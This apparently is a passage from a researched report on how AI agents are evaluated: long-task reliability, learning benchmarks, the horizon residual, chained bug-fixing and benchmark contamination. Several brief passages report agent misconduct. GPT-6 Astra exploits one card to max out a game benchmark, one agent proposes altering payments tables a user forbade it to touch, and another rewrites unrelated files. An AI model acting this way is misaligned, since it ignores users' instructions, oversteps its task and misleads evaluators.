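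Early errors don't show a lack of reasoning, however. Suppose a model knows the procedure and makes each move correctly with probability 0.99, whatever the size of the puzzle. It would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five discs, 53% with six, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine. This would look like a collapse on a graph, even though the model used the same method throughout. Half the time, it would make its first error within 69 moves, which is roughly where the real models went wrong. A constant error rate isn't the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten. The errors weren't just due to unlucky random choices of words either, because Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight discs when it always picked its most likely next token, and solved 18% of those puzzles when it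 picked with some randomness.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested execution separately from planning. The researchers gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, so it needed no plan or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B nearly always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Mistakes also led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell, except in recent reasoning models.

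Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal over many steps. If each step succeeds independently, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of finishing 693. In another version of the test, GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, compared with 432 for the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. Sinha and colleagues think people assume execution is easy once you know what to do, and so mistake errors of execution for failures of reasoning. This fits the Apple result that giving models the procedure didn't help.

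Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that the model didn't have to write a long answer. It still failed at around eight discs, which is evidence against output length as the main cause. On River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, where most of the models in the Apple study had already collapsed. It had much more difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of crossings work.

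By November 2025, a system built from language models had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves, without error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how the system split the work into very small steps and corrected errors along the way. The Apple researchers had found that models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long, exact procedure on their own. They had much less reason to conclude that the models lacked general problem-solving ability, because the models failed different puzzles for different reasons.

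Shojaee and colleagues defend excluding tools by comparing the models to a student in a mathematics exam. A teacher who sets an integral to be solved by hand already knows the answer and wants to know whether the student understands. Excluding tools makes sense in a test of understanding, but a company choosing a migration agent needs to know whether the agent can complete the migration with the tools it will have.

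### Familiar problems with changes

Researchers can also make memorised answers useless by altering a problem that models already solve well. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 such tasks. For example, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10. They also worked with an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The reasoning stays the same under the new rules, so a model with a general method should do about as well as before.

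GPT-4 and three other models consistently did worse under the new rules, though they still beat chance on most tasks. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood these rules, for instance by asking which number follows another in base 9. They concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on narrow procedures that fitted only the usual rules. People who know how to add are also slower and less accurate in base 9. A drop in performance therefore shows that familiarity helps, but we would need further evidence to conclude that a model lacks a general method.

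A year later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They turned 100 problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, making 50 sets of 100 questions. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. In another version, they added an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average, and scores fell by up to 65%. They suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

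Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Chance could explain why Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst, a gap Mirzadeh and colleagues found remarkable because the reasoning was the same in every set. If a model got each question right with an independent probability of 0.8, the best and worst of 50 sets would differ by about 18 points through luck alone. For GPT-4o, the drop from the original questions was negligible. The results with irrelevant remarks are more convincing, although a pupil used to exercises where every number matters might make the same mistake.

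These results describe models from 2023 and 2024. More recent models cope much better with unfamiliar conditions. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models do nearly as well at this in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Models have also improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Koplow and colleagues treat reported solutions to unsolved problems as a sign that reasoning models have some capacity for OOD reasoning. Their example is the one OpenAI released in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The training data could not have contained the answer to an unsolved problem, so solving one is much stronger evidence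 against mere imitation than a good score on altered school problems.

### Learning during a task

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience. A model plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a long and mostly card-based board game, ten times in a row, and only the last two games count. A game takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it, and that it needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision can't account for a low score. The model has to discover the 21 objectives for itself. It gets the rulebook and a folder for notes. Software condenses earlier text to save space, and after that the model can keep specific details only in its notes.

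When Epoch AI launched the test in July 2026, it found very little improvement even over 30 games. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that newer models did modestly better than older ones, but only because they started from a higher level. Records of individual games partly explain the low scores. Damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to damage, and a player who makes random moves loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, so their days lasted about eight rounds, compared with about fifteen for the expert. The models also tried few kinds of deck, although most of their games were for practice. A strategy guide by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later, more detailed guide helped more.

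A high final score wouldn't prove that a model had learned, since it might have played just as well from the start. Epoch AI therefore added a control in which a model gets only two games and instructions to score as high as it can immediately. The learning score is the score after practice minus this control score. In July the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Epoch AI had measured a gain of five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, and gains of two to three for other leading models.

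GPT-6 Astra's results show that a model can score very well without playing well. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that it got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it bypass many of the game's difficulties. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning more broadly than by whether a model finds "one weird trick". The ban makes sense for a test of a mechanism. If the aim were to win the game, finding the card would be good play, and it may well have taken some learning.

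Completing a long project can show that an agent learned something it needed, but not that it got better at the work. Suppose a company's database contains undocumented status codes. An agent can't migrate it correctly without finding out what the codes mean, so if it succeeds, it must have acquired that information during the job and used it. But it might have made as many mistakes in the last hundred tables as in the first hundred, and corrected them all. To detect improvement, evaluators could compare early and late tables of equal difficulty, or give the second half of the job to a fresh copy of the agent without the original's notes. This would apply EBR-bench's control to real work, without relying on a board game, which Epoch AI considers a reasonable proxy for learning on the job.

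ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, measures learning by counting actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a completion score alone wouldn't show how efficiently a model learned to complete a game. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline.

### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of their language, from performance, what they say with limited memory and attention. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. A person or a machine may fail a test because of a limitation unrelated to the ability being tested, so Firestone called for comparisons that are fair to both. For example, image-recognition systems can label a meaningless pattern as an armadillo, which seems absurd to a person. But in an earlier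 study, Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou found that people often chose the same label as the machine when they had to choose from labels like those available to it.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term "anthropocentric bias" for two related mistakes in testing language models. One is overlooking a condition that keeps a model from showing an ability it has. For example, researchers had found that models did worse than people on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice and the models hadn't. When Andrew Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, the models did better than the people. The other mistake is dismissing a model's way of solving a problem because people solve it differently. A researcher designing a mechanism test risks this second mistake if their idea of what the task requires comes from how people do it.

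The format of a test can greatly change a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, but R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports a nearly perfect score with a custom adapter that kept the model's reasoning. On EBR-bench, Epoch AI found that when the software condensed previous text early, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. An outside audit of EBR-bench concluded that it "may measure continual learning" but elicits less of it than models are capable of. Epoch AI largely accepts this but still wants to know how well models manage their own notes.

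It is easy to blame a model's failure on the test format, so that explanation needs its own test. If the supposed obstacle caused the failure, removing it should let the model succeed. Models did succeed when Koplow and colleagues let them run code. But they still failed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for shorter Tower of Hanoi answers, so output length is a poor explanation for that failure.

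Narrow tests are also easy to train for. A program that generates endless puzzles and checks the answers automatically is as useful for training a model as for testing it. After practising on a million hidden formulas, a model might find the next term every time without getting better at anything else. Epoch AI thinks focused training could plausibly raise scores on Earthborne Rangers and similar games, and that companies probably haven't made this a priority. The learning score gives some protection, because training on the game should raise a model's score both with and without practice.

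### The case for controlled tests

Mechanism tests are usually much cheaper than whole-task tests. Koplow and colleagues ran all their experiments on small models in under 80 hours of computing on A100 chips, while a single attempt at SWE Refactor Bench may take 30 hours. The interviewer on an Epoch AI podcast says that developers now spend millions of dollars on benchmarks that may saturate within a year or two, and that one that takes six months to build may be saturated by the time it is ready. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks the higher spending is fine but accepts the delay as an argument for smaller benchmarks that researchers can develop quickly.

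Controlled tests can also explain a failure. If an agent leaves a dozen broken references in a migrated database, it may have chosen a bad order, lost track of its own changes or miscopied names. Evaluators can give it a correct plan, as Sinha and colleagues did in their running-total tests, and see whether the errors remain. If they do, better planning won't help, and the developer would do better to add a check after each step.

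A whole-task test may also miss a weakness because nothing in the task exposes it. An agent may finish ten migrations and then fail on one where the customer mentions an irrelevant old table. *GSM-Symbolic* includes irrelevant remarks to expose this kind of weakness deliberately. Similarly, a perfect score in Earthborne Rangers didn't show whether GPT-6 Astra could manage damage to its deck, because the overpowered card had largely removed the need.

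Finally, a test of separate steps can measure progress while whole-task scores are still zero. If a model gets each step of a hidden formula right 60% of the time, it will get 16 steps in a row only about three times in 10,000. A test of the whole formula would hardly distinguish it from a model that can't do a single step, even though a modest improvement might soon make it useful. Early warning matters most for dangerous abilities. Epoch AI points out that tests before release can't put a limit on what a model can do if it can improve at a task through repeated attempts. Before a model completes a harmful project, anyone worried about this needs to know whether models can learn this way.

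### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computation directly, and can sometimes show which mechanism it used. In 2025 Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The researchers found internal activity representing possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", that appeared before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". Because changing the internal activity changed the whole line, the experiment is much better evidence of planning than a good rhyme would be.

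The same research shows that a hypothesis based on human methods can be wrong even when the model gives the right answer and the expected explanation. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had added them, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

Current methods recover only part of a model's computation, so failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that it's absent. Finding one doesn't show how reliably the model uses it. If evaluators discovered that an agent plans the order in which it migrates tables, they would still have to test it on some migrations to learn whether it plans well enough.

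## Whether scores on parts predict success on the whole

Suppose evaluators have tested an agent on every stage of a database migration, from recreating the tables to changing the application code. If they could predict from the stage scores how often the agent would finish a whole migration, they wouldn't need to test whole migrations. To check whether such predictions are accurate, Peng and colleagues propose that evaluators first use the stage scores to predict how often the agent should complete the whole task, then run the whole task many times and compare the actual success rate with the prediction.

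### The product prediction

The simplest way to predict success on a whole task is to multiply the success rates of its stages. If an agent recreates the tables correctly 90% of the time, and then copies the data correctly 80% of the time, it should do both correctly 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). The second rate must be the agent's success rate when the tables are already correct, so evaluators start each stage from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the project with all the earlier stages completed correctly.

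Peng and colleagues describe a coding agent that must make four independent repairs. It succeeds at each repair 80% of the time when evaluators test them separately, so it should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). It would therefore fail at the whole task more often than not, even if it had no special weakness on long tasks. But if it completes all four in only 10% of attempts, something that the separate tests don't measure is lowering its performance.

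The horizon residual measures this gap. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the predicted success rate to the actual one, which here is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. The agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its separate scores predict.

A positive residual means the agent does worse on the whole task than predicted, and a residual near zero means the prediction was about right. A weak agent can also have a residual of zero, if it is predicted to finish 2% of migrations and does finish 2%. A negative residual means the agent does better than predicted. In a migration, it might learn the company's naming conventions from the first few tables and make fewer mistakes on the rest, or notice an early error later and go back to fix it.

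Evaluators can easily get the prediction wrong if they multiply averages. Suppose an agent never fails a stage in half of a set of four-stage tasks, and passes each stage 60% of the time in the other half. Its average stage score is 80%, so multiplying across four stages again gives a prediction of 41%. But it will complete about 56% of the tasks, because it finishes all the easy ones and 13% of the others. The residual would be negative even though the agent gained nothing from doing the work as a whole. Peng and colleagues therefore make a separate prediction for each task and then average them.

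Checkpoints cause other problems. An agent may store customer numbers as text, while the checkpoint for the next stage stores them as integers. Both choices are valid, but the two stage scores together don't describe any possible migration. A checkpoint can also show the agent how the job divides into stages, which it would otherwise have to work out. An agent that starts each stage afresh may also get more time in total. Peng and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several reasonable divisions of the task and trusting the result only if the residual always has the same sign. If the agent can retry a stage or take a different route, simply multiplying the stage scores no longer works, and evaluators need to simulate the possible paths.

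### Locating a mismatch

If evaluators can also check the whole-task runs at the end of each stage, they can divide the residual between the stages. Peng and colleagues imagine contributions of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 from the four repairs. Developers would look first at the third repair, which has the largest contribution. Its 0.6 means that the agent passes that repair only 44% of the time during the whole task, compared with 80% when it starts from a checkpoint.

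The cause may lie earlier, however. In a migration, an agent could choose the wrong type for a column in the first stage and pass every check until the application code reads that column in the third. Evaluators also can't tell from the residual whether the cause was a confusing record of earlier work, a damaged file or a forgotten instruction. The same difficulty arises in Peng and colleagues' results on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software tasks. None of the 71 runs in which the software condensed the agent's earlier text succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the other runs. The condensing may have removed something important, or the agents may already have been in trouble and kept going until they ran out of space. Evaluators could find out by repeating the same tasks with and without condensing.

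The comparison also takes a lot of testing. With 50 attempts at each of the four repairs and 50 at the whole task, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a 95% range for the residual of about 0.5 to 2.3, which means the agent could be succeeding anywhere from a tenth to a little over half as often as predicted. About nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the whole-task attempts, because only five of them succeeded. Evaluators who want a precise residual therefore have to run more whole-task attempts, which are expensive and which they may have hoped to avoid.

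### Three causes of decline

Agents usually do worse as tasks get longer, for at least three possible reasons. The first is that a longer task has more stages at which the agent can fail. If this were the only reason, an agent working on forty tables would do no worse on the fortieth than on the first, but it would have to get all forty right.

A longer task may also contain harder steps. A small database migration might involve only plain tables, while a large one might include stored programs that nobody has documented. Evaluators can check for this by testing the same agent on each step from a correct starting point.

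Finally, the agent's earlier work can make its later work harder. It may have left errors in the database, or filled its context window with old output that distracts it, which some researchers call context rot. To detect either problem, evaluators can leave the task unchanged and replace the history, for example by repairing the database or clearing the conversation.

The product prediction accounts for the first two causes, because it includes every stage and uses the agent's measured success on the hard ones. A positive residual therefore suggests the third cause, as long as the separate tests gave the agent the same information and resources as the whole task did.

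### Fixing one bug after another

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's earlier changes affect its later work. It arranges 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects in 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long. The bugs in a chain involve overlapping code. Jin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with three ways of managing the context window.

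In one condition, the agent began each bug with the developers' own fixes for the earlier bugs in place. In the other, it began with its own earlier fixes in place, but in a new conversation for each bug. On average, agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when they started from their own. The table shows averages over the models and settings. The columns for single bugs cover only the three-bug chains.

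| Starting state | First bug | Second bug | Third bug | Every bug in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 55% | 63% | 65% | 20% |
| The agent's own earlier changes | 56% | 35% | 22% | 17% |

When agents started from the correct state, the later bugs were slightly easier than the first, so harder steps can't explain the decline in the second row. With the simplest way of managing context, agents working from their own earlier changes failed to fix a second or third bug 663 times. In 318 of these cases, the same model had fixed the same bug from the correct state. Some of these 318 failures may be due to chance, because an agent that fixes a bug once won't necessarily fix it again.

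In a few cases the agent had changed too much. While fixing a bug in a project called amaranth, one agent also rewrote three unrelated files. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. More often, the agent had changed too little. In a project called MONAI, the developers' fix covered five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report mentioned. A test for a later bug then failed, although the agent had fixed that bug correctly. Among failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, the agent had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much.

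The difference in the last column of the table is much smaller. The 20% is the share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug when given a correct start for each, so it is in effect the product prediction, worked out chain by chain. The actual rate was 17%, so the horizon residual is ln(20/17), or only about 0.16. Agents fixed the third bug in 22% of chains and all three bugs in 17%, so about three-quarters of their successes on the third bug came after they had fixed the first two. Most of the drop in performance on later bugs seems to have followed a failed fix, when the agent could no longer complete the chain.

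Whether this damage matters depends on what the user needs. A company that must have every bug fixed loses little, because the chain had already failed, but one that wants as many fixes as possible loses more than a third of them. A residual calculated only from complete successes would miss most of that loss, so evaluators should also compare the number of stages completed. Multiplying the wrong scores would make the predicted success rate too low. The cube of 36.5% is less than 5%, far below the 17% of chains that agents completed, because failures tend to occur in the same chains.

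Jin and colleagues chose chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs from a correct start, so the success rates don't represent bugs in general. The chains were also only three bugs long, and a small residual at that length doesn't show that it would stay small over thirty bugs.

### Building a project over many stages

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied longer sequences. The researchers divided part of the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of changes with a common purpose, such as adding a feature. An agent receives each milestone after finishing the ones that milestone depends on, and it builds on its own code throughout. For comparison, the researchers also gave agents each milestone separately, starting from the project's real code.

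Leading models scored over 80% on separate milestones, but the best score in continuous work was Claude Opus 4.6's 38.03%. The drop was largest on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These scores can't be multiplied together to predict success on the whole, because they aren't success rates. Deng and colleagues combine two measures, both based on automatic tests. One is the share of tests for the new feature that the agent gets to pass. The other is roughly the share of the tests it affected that it fixed rather than broke. An average milestone has about 17 tests for new features and more than 6,000 for existing ones. An agent that passed all 17 but broke 51 of the existing tests, less than 1% of them, would score only about 41%. If it never repaired the fault, the same 51 tests could lower its score at later milestones too.

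In continuous work, the best agent completed only 13.37% of milestones, where completing one means passing every test. Most of those came early in a project or depended on little earlier work. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but they also broke existing ones and often left them broken. Late in the projects, a growing share of failures came from earlier mistakes. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write new code but couldn't keep the rest of the system working. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so today's agents may do much better on both measures.

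A horizon residual for whole projects would be hard to calculate even with proper success rates. The projects average 14 milestones. An agent that completed each milestone with probability 0.8 would finish about 4% of such projects, and evaluators would need hundreds of runs to tell 4% from 1%. Sequences of three or four milestones would be more informative.

### Errors in the agent's own history

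In both of these experiments, the agent's mistakes changed the project it was working on. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in their running-total experiment and found that mistakes in the text a model reads back can also reduce its accuracy. To separate this effect from that of length, they compared a model's accuracy at turn 100 after equally long histories with different proportions of errors. Even with no errors in the history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone also reduced their accuracy.

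Two larger models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as Sinha and colleagues added mistakes to it. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models did not get worse with added mistakes, perhaps because their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning.

An agent usually can't protect itself this way during a migration. It can ignore a wrong total in its notes, but it still has to work with a table it built incorrectly. This would explain why agents in ChainSWE gained almost nothing on average from keeping their earlier conversations, fixing 36.9% of bugs with them and 36.5% without. GPT-5.5 was an exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%.

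In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for where agents break down in four kinds of work: using websites, operating a computer with text commands, querying databases and controlling a simulated robot. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens a task by adding necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. As tasks got longer, success held up at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after only a small extension in website tasks and after a larger one in database tasks.

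If an agent passes each added part with the same probability, its success rate falls fastest at the beginning and then levels off. Compounding alone therefore wouldn't produce a plateau followed by a sharp drop. That shape suggests that the later parts were harder or that the agent's history had started to cause errors. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the parts separately and combine the results, so we can't tell which from their curves.

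They classified the failures. In their examples from database work, one agent deletes the backup before it finishes transferring the data, which is a planning error. Another is told by the user never to touch the payments tables, but later proposes removing an index from them. The instruction is still in its context window, but the agent no longer takes it into account. A third leaves a filter out of an early table, and every analysis that uses the table inherits the error.

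Overall, 72.5% of failures belonged to categories that arise as the work proceeds, such as planning errors, misread instructions and accumulated mistakes. The other 27.5% involved forgotten instructions, limited memory or false assumptions. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers compared them with one human expert's labels on 40 runs. Agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, two human experts who labelled 40 runs agreed with each other only at 0.61, so the proportions are rough. Wang and colleagues also conclude that better models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, but their data give little support for this because they labelled failures without testing any remedy.

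### Predicting results from abilities

The best evidence for testing parts comes from ADeLe, a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe in the *Nature* paper *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They rate a question's demands on 18 scales, rather than dividing a task into stages, and then estimate the level of demand a model can handle on each scale. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two rate how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

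Each scale has written descriptions of levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale.

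These profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. One of the models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question needs level 2 or less on each scale, and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems at levels around 4 and 5. Someone who saw only one of these scores might conclude that the model can reason or that it can't, depending on which one they saw.

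For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor that takes a question's ratings and estimates the chance of a correct answer. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The averages were 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of training and 0.75 for benchmarks left out entirely. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of 1 to 4 percentage points.

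A rival predictor, a Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, did equally well on familiar tasks but dropped to 0.79 on new tasks and fell much further than ADeLe on new benchmarks. The ratings apparently capture something that also applies to unfamiliar questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88%. That figure seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of predictions were right.

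ADeLe also gives a reason to be careful with component tests, because many benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions varied mainly in how much attention a model needed to find the relevant details. TimeQA and TempReason, two tests of reasoning about time, varied more in the general knowledge they required. Evaluators who multiplied such scores to predict success on a whole task would be using the wrong success rates for its stages.

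The Volume scale, which rates the amount of work, is the most relevant to long tasks. In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if all ten are right. Each addition is easy, but the chance of at least one error grows with the number of additions, as in the product prediction. The ADeLe Team reports that Volume predicted results very well, though adding the other scales improved the predictions a good deal.

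The researchers did not test ADeLe on long agent tasks. They acknowledge in the preprint that few of the questions require a model to interact with its surroundings or adapt its decisions, and in the *Nature* paper they leave more open-ended agent tasks to future work. The newest of the 15 models date from around the beginning of 2025. The ADeLe Team accepts that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since then, and invites other researchers to help extend the scales.

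Ratings would also be harder to use for long agent tasks than for separate questions, because a rating describes a task before the agent begins and the agent changes the task as it works. In ChainSWE, the report for the third bug is the same whether the project contains the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs or the agent's own. A prediction based only on the report would be the same in both cases, but the actual success rate was 65% with the developers' fixes and 22% with the agent's. Evaluators could rate the project as the agent left it, but only after the agent had done the earlier work.

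### Deployment and diagnosis

A company choosing an agent needs what Peng and colleagues call a deployment benchmark, while a developer improving one needs what they call a diagnostic benchmark. A deployment benchmark has to keep everything that makes failures hard to explain, including the agent's own mistakes and its chances to recover from them. A diagnostic benchmark needs checkpoints that researchers can restore and conditions they can change one at a time, which makes it less like real work.

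Each test can miss what the other would show. An agent that finishes 10% of four-stage migrations might pass each stage 56% of the time. Multiplying the stage scores then predicts the whole-task score correctly, and the agent needs to get better at the individual stages. Another agent with the same whole-task score might pass each stage 80% of the time when started from a checkpoint, but fail most full migrations because of its own earlier errors. Its developer could then add a check after every stage, or restore the last good copy of the database when something breaks. Developers need the stage scores to choose between these remedies and improving the agent at each stage.

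The company couldn't predict from the stage scores alone how many migrations an agent would finish. An agent that passes each of the four stages 80% of the time may finish 41% of migrations or only 10%, and the company can only find out which by having it do some full migrations.

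## Showing that a task was not in the training data

When a company tests an agent on some full migrations, it can use the results to predict how the agent will do on the next one only if the agent didn't already have the answers. The training data may have included the exact task, a very similar one, or only the skills it requires, and success means something different in each case. Evaluators often miss these differences because they classify tasks only as held out or contaminated.

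### Degrees of novelty

| What the model met in training | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| The task and its answer | The company once published its finished PostgreSQL scripts | The agent can reproduce stored work |
| A near copy | Another customer of the same software vendor published a migration of almost identical tables | The agent can adapt a known solution |
| The same kind of task | The developer had the model practise on thousands of other migrations | The agent can do migrations like those it practised on |
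| Only the general skills | The model learned SQL and programming but never practised a whole migration | The agent can combine its skills in an unfamiliar kind of work |
| A problem without a known answer | Nobody has found a way to convert one of the company's programs | The agent found the answer itself |

Most practice of this sort happens during reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The rows don't form a single scale, because a model that proves something nobody had proved before can't have copied the proof, but may have practised on thousands of other mathematical proofs.

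Evaluators often can't tell which row applies, because few developers publish their training data. The training data for Olmo 3, an open model, is public. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's general training text and all the data from its later training stages for semantic duplicates. These are examples that are worded differently from a test problem but still teach the model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition programming problems. Developers' data-cleaning filters mostly check for shared wording, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

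Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo on copies of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, whether the copies were exact or reworded. When they made reworded copies as rare as the duplicates in the real data, about four in every 10,000 examples, scores on the other half still rose by 10 or 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly didn't improve. For MuSR, this is only weak evidence that the gains don't extend to other tests, because the related test was so hard that Olmo scored little better than chance on it. The models were small and the problems short, but the experiment shows that training on copies of some tasks in a test can improve a model's score on the others, even if those others were never in the training data.

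### Whether practice weakens the evidence

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason through the next question, while the second can rely on something like "muscle memory". If so, a correct answer from the second model is much weaker evidence of reasoning.

People acquire most professional skills through practice. A company would rather hire an engineer who has done 200 migrations than one who has done none, and nobody would call that experience contamination. *ConStat* (2024) takes a similar view. It notes that models train on so much of the internet that they have probably seen examples of almost any task, and it defines contamination as inflated benchmark performance that doesn't carry over to the real task. By this definition, practice isn't contamination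 if it makes an agent better at customers' migrations as well as at the test.

The disagreement is mostly about what the evaluators want to conclude. If they want to know whether an agent can do migrations, they can ignore how it learned, as long as the test migrations are new and varied. But if the agent has practised thousands of migrations, another one is a poor test of whether it can take on an unfamiliar kind of work, because it would probably succeed even if it couldn't learn anything else.

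Practice tasks can also be less varied than their number suggests. If a developer generates thousands of practice databases with one program, the agent might learn patterns specific to that program's output. *ConStat* suggests checking for this by comparing a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a reference test of the same skill. For example, researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of questions, to match the GSM8K word problems. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions. The comparison relies on the two tests being equally hard, which is easier to arrange for word problems than for database migrations.

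### SWE-bench Verified

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI agents in software engineering. Its tasks come from SWE-bench, a larger 2023 collection based on 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a bug report or change request that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent receives the report or request and the code from before the developers' change, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. It passes if its code passes hidden tests, some of which check that it solved the problem and others that it didn't break anything else.

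Many of the original tasks were unfair because the issue report was vague or the tests rejected correct solutions. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had 1,699 tasks reviewed, each by three software engineers, and kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the number of reviewers at 93.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. That February, it reported problems with both the tests and the models' training in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

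OpenAI looked for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three could recite details of some tasks. Given a phrase from one report about Django, a system for building websites, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact lines of the official fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the official change to another project word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task's description and the fix.

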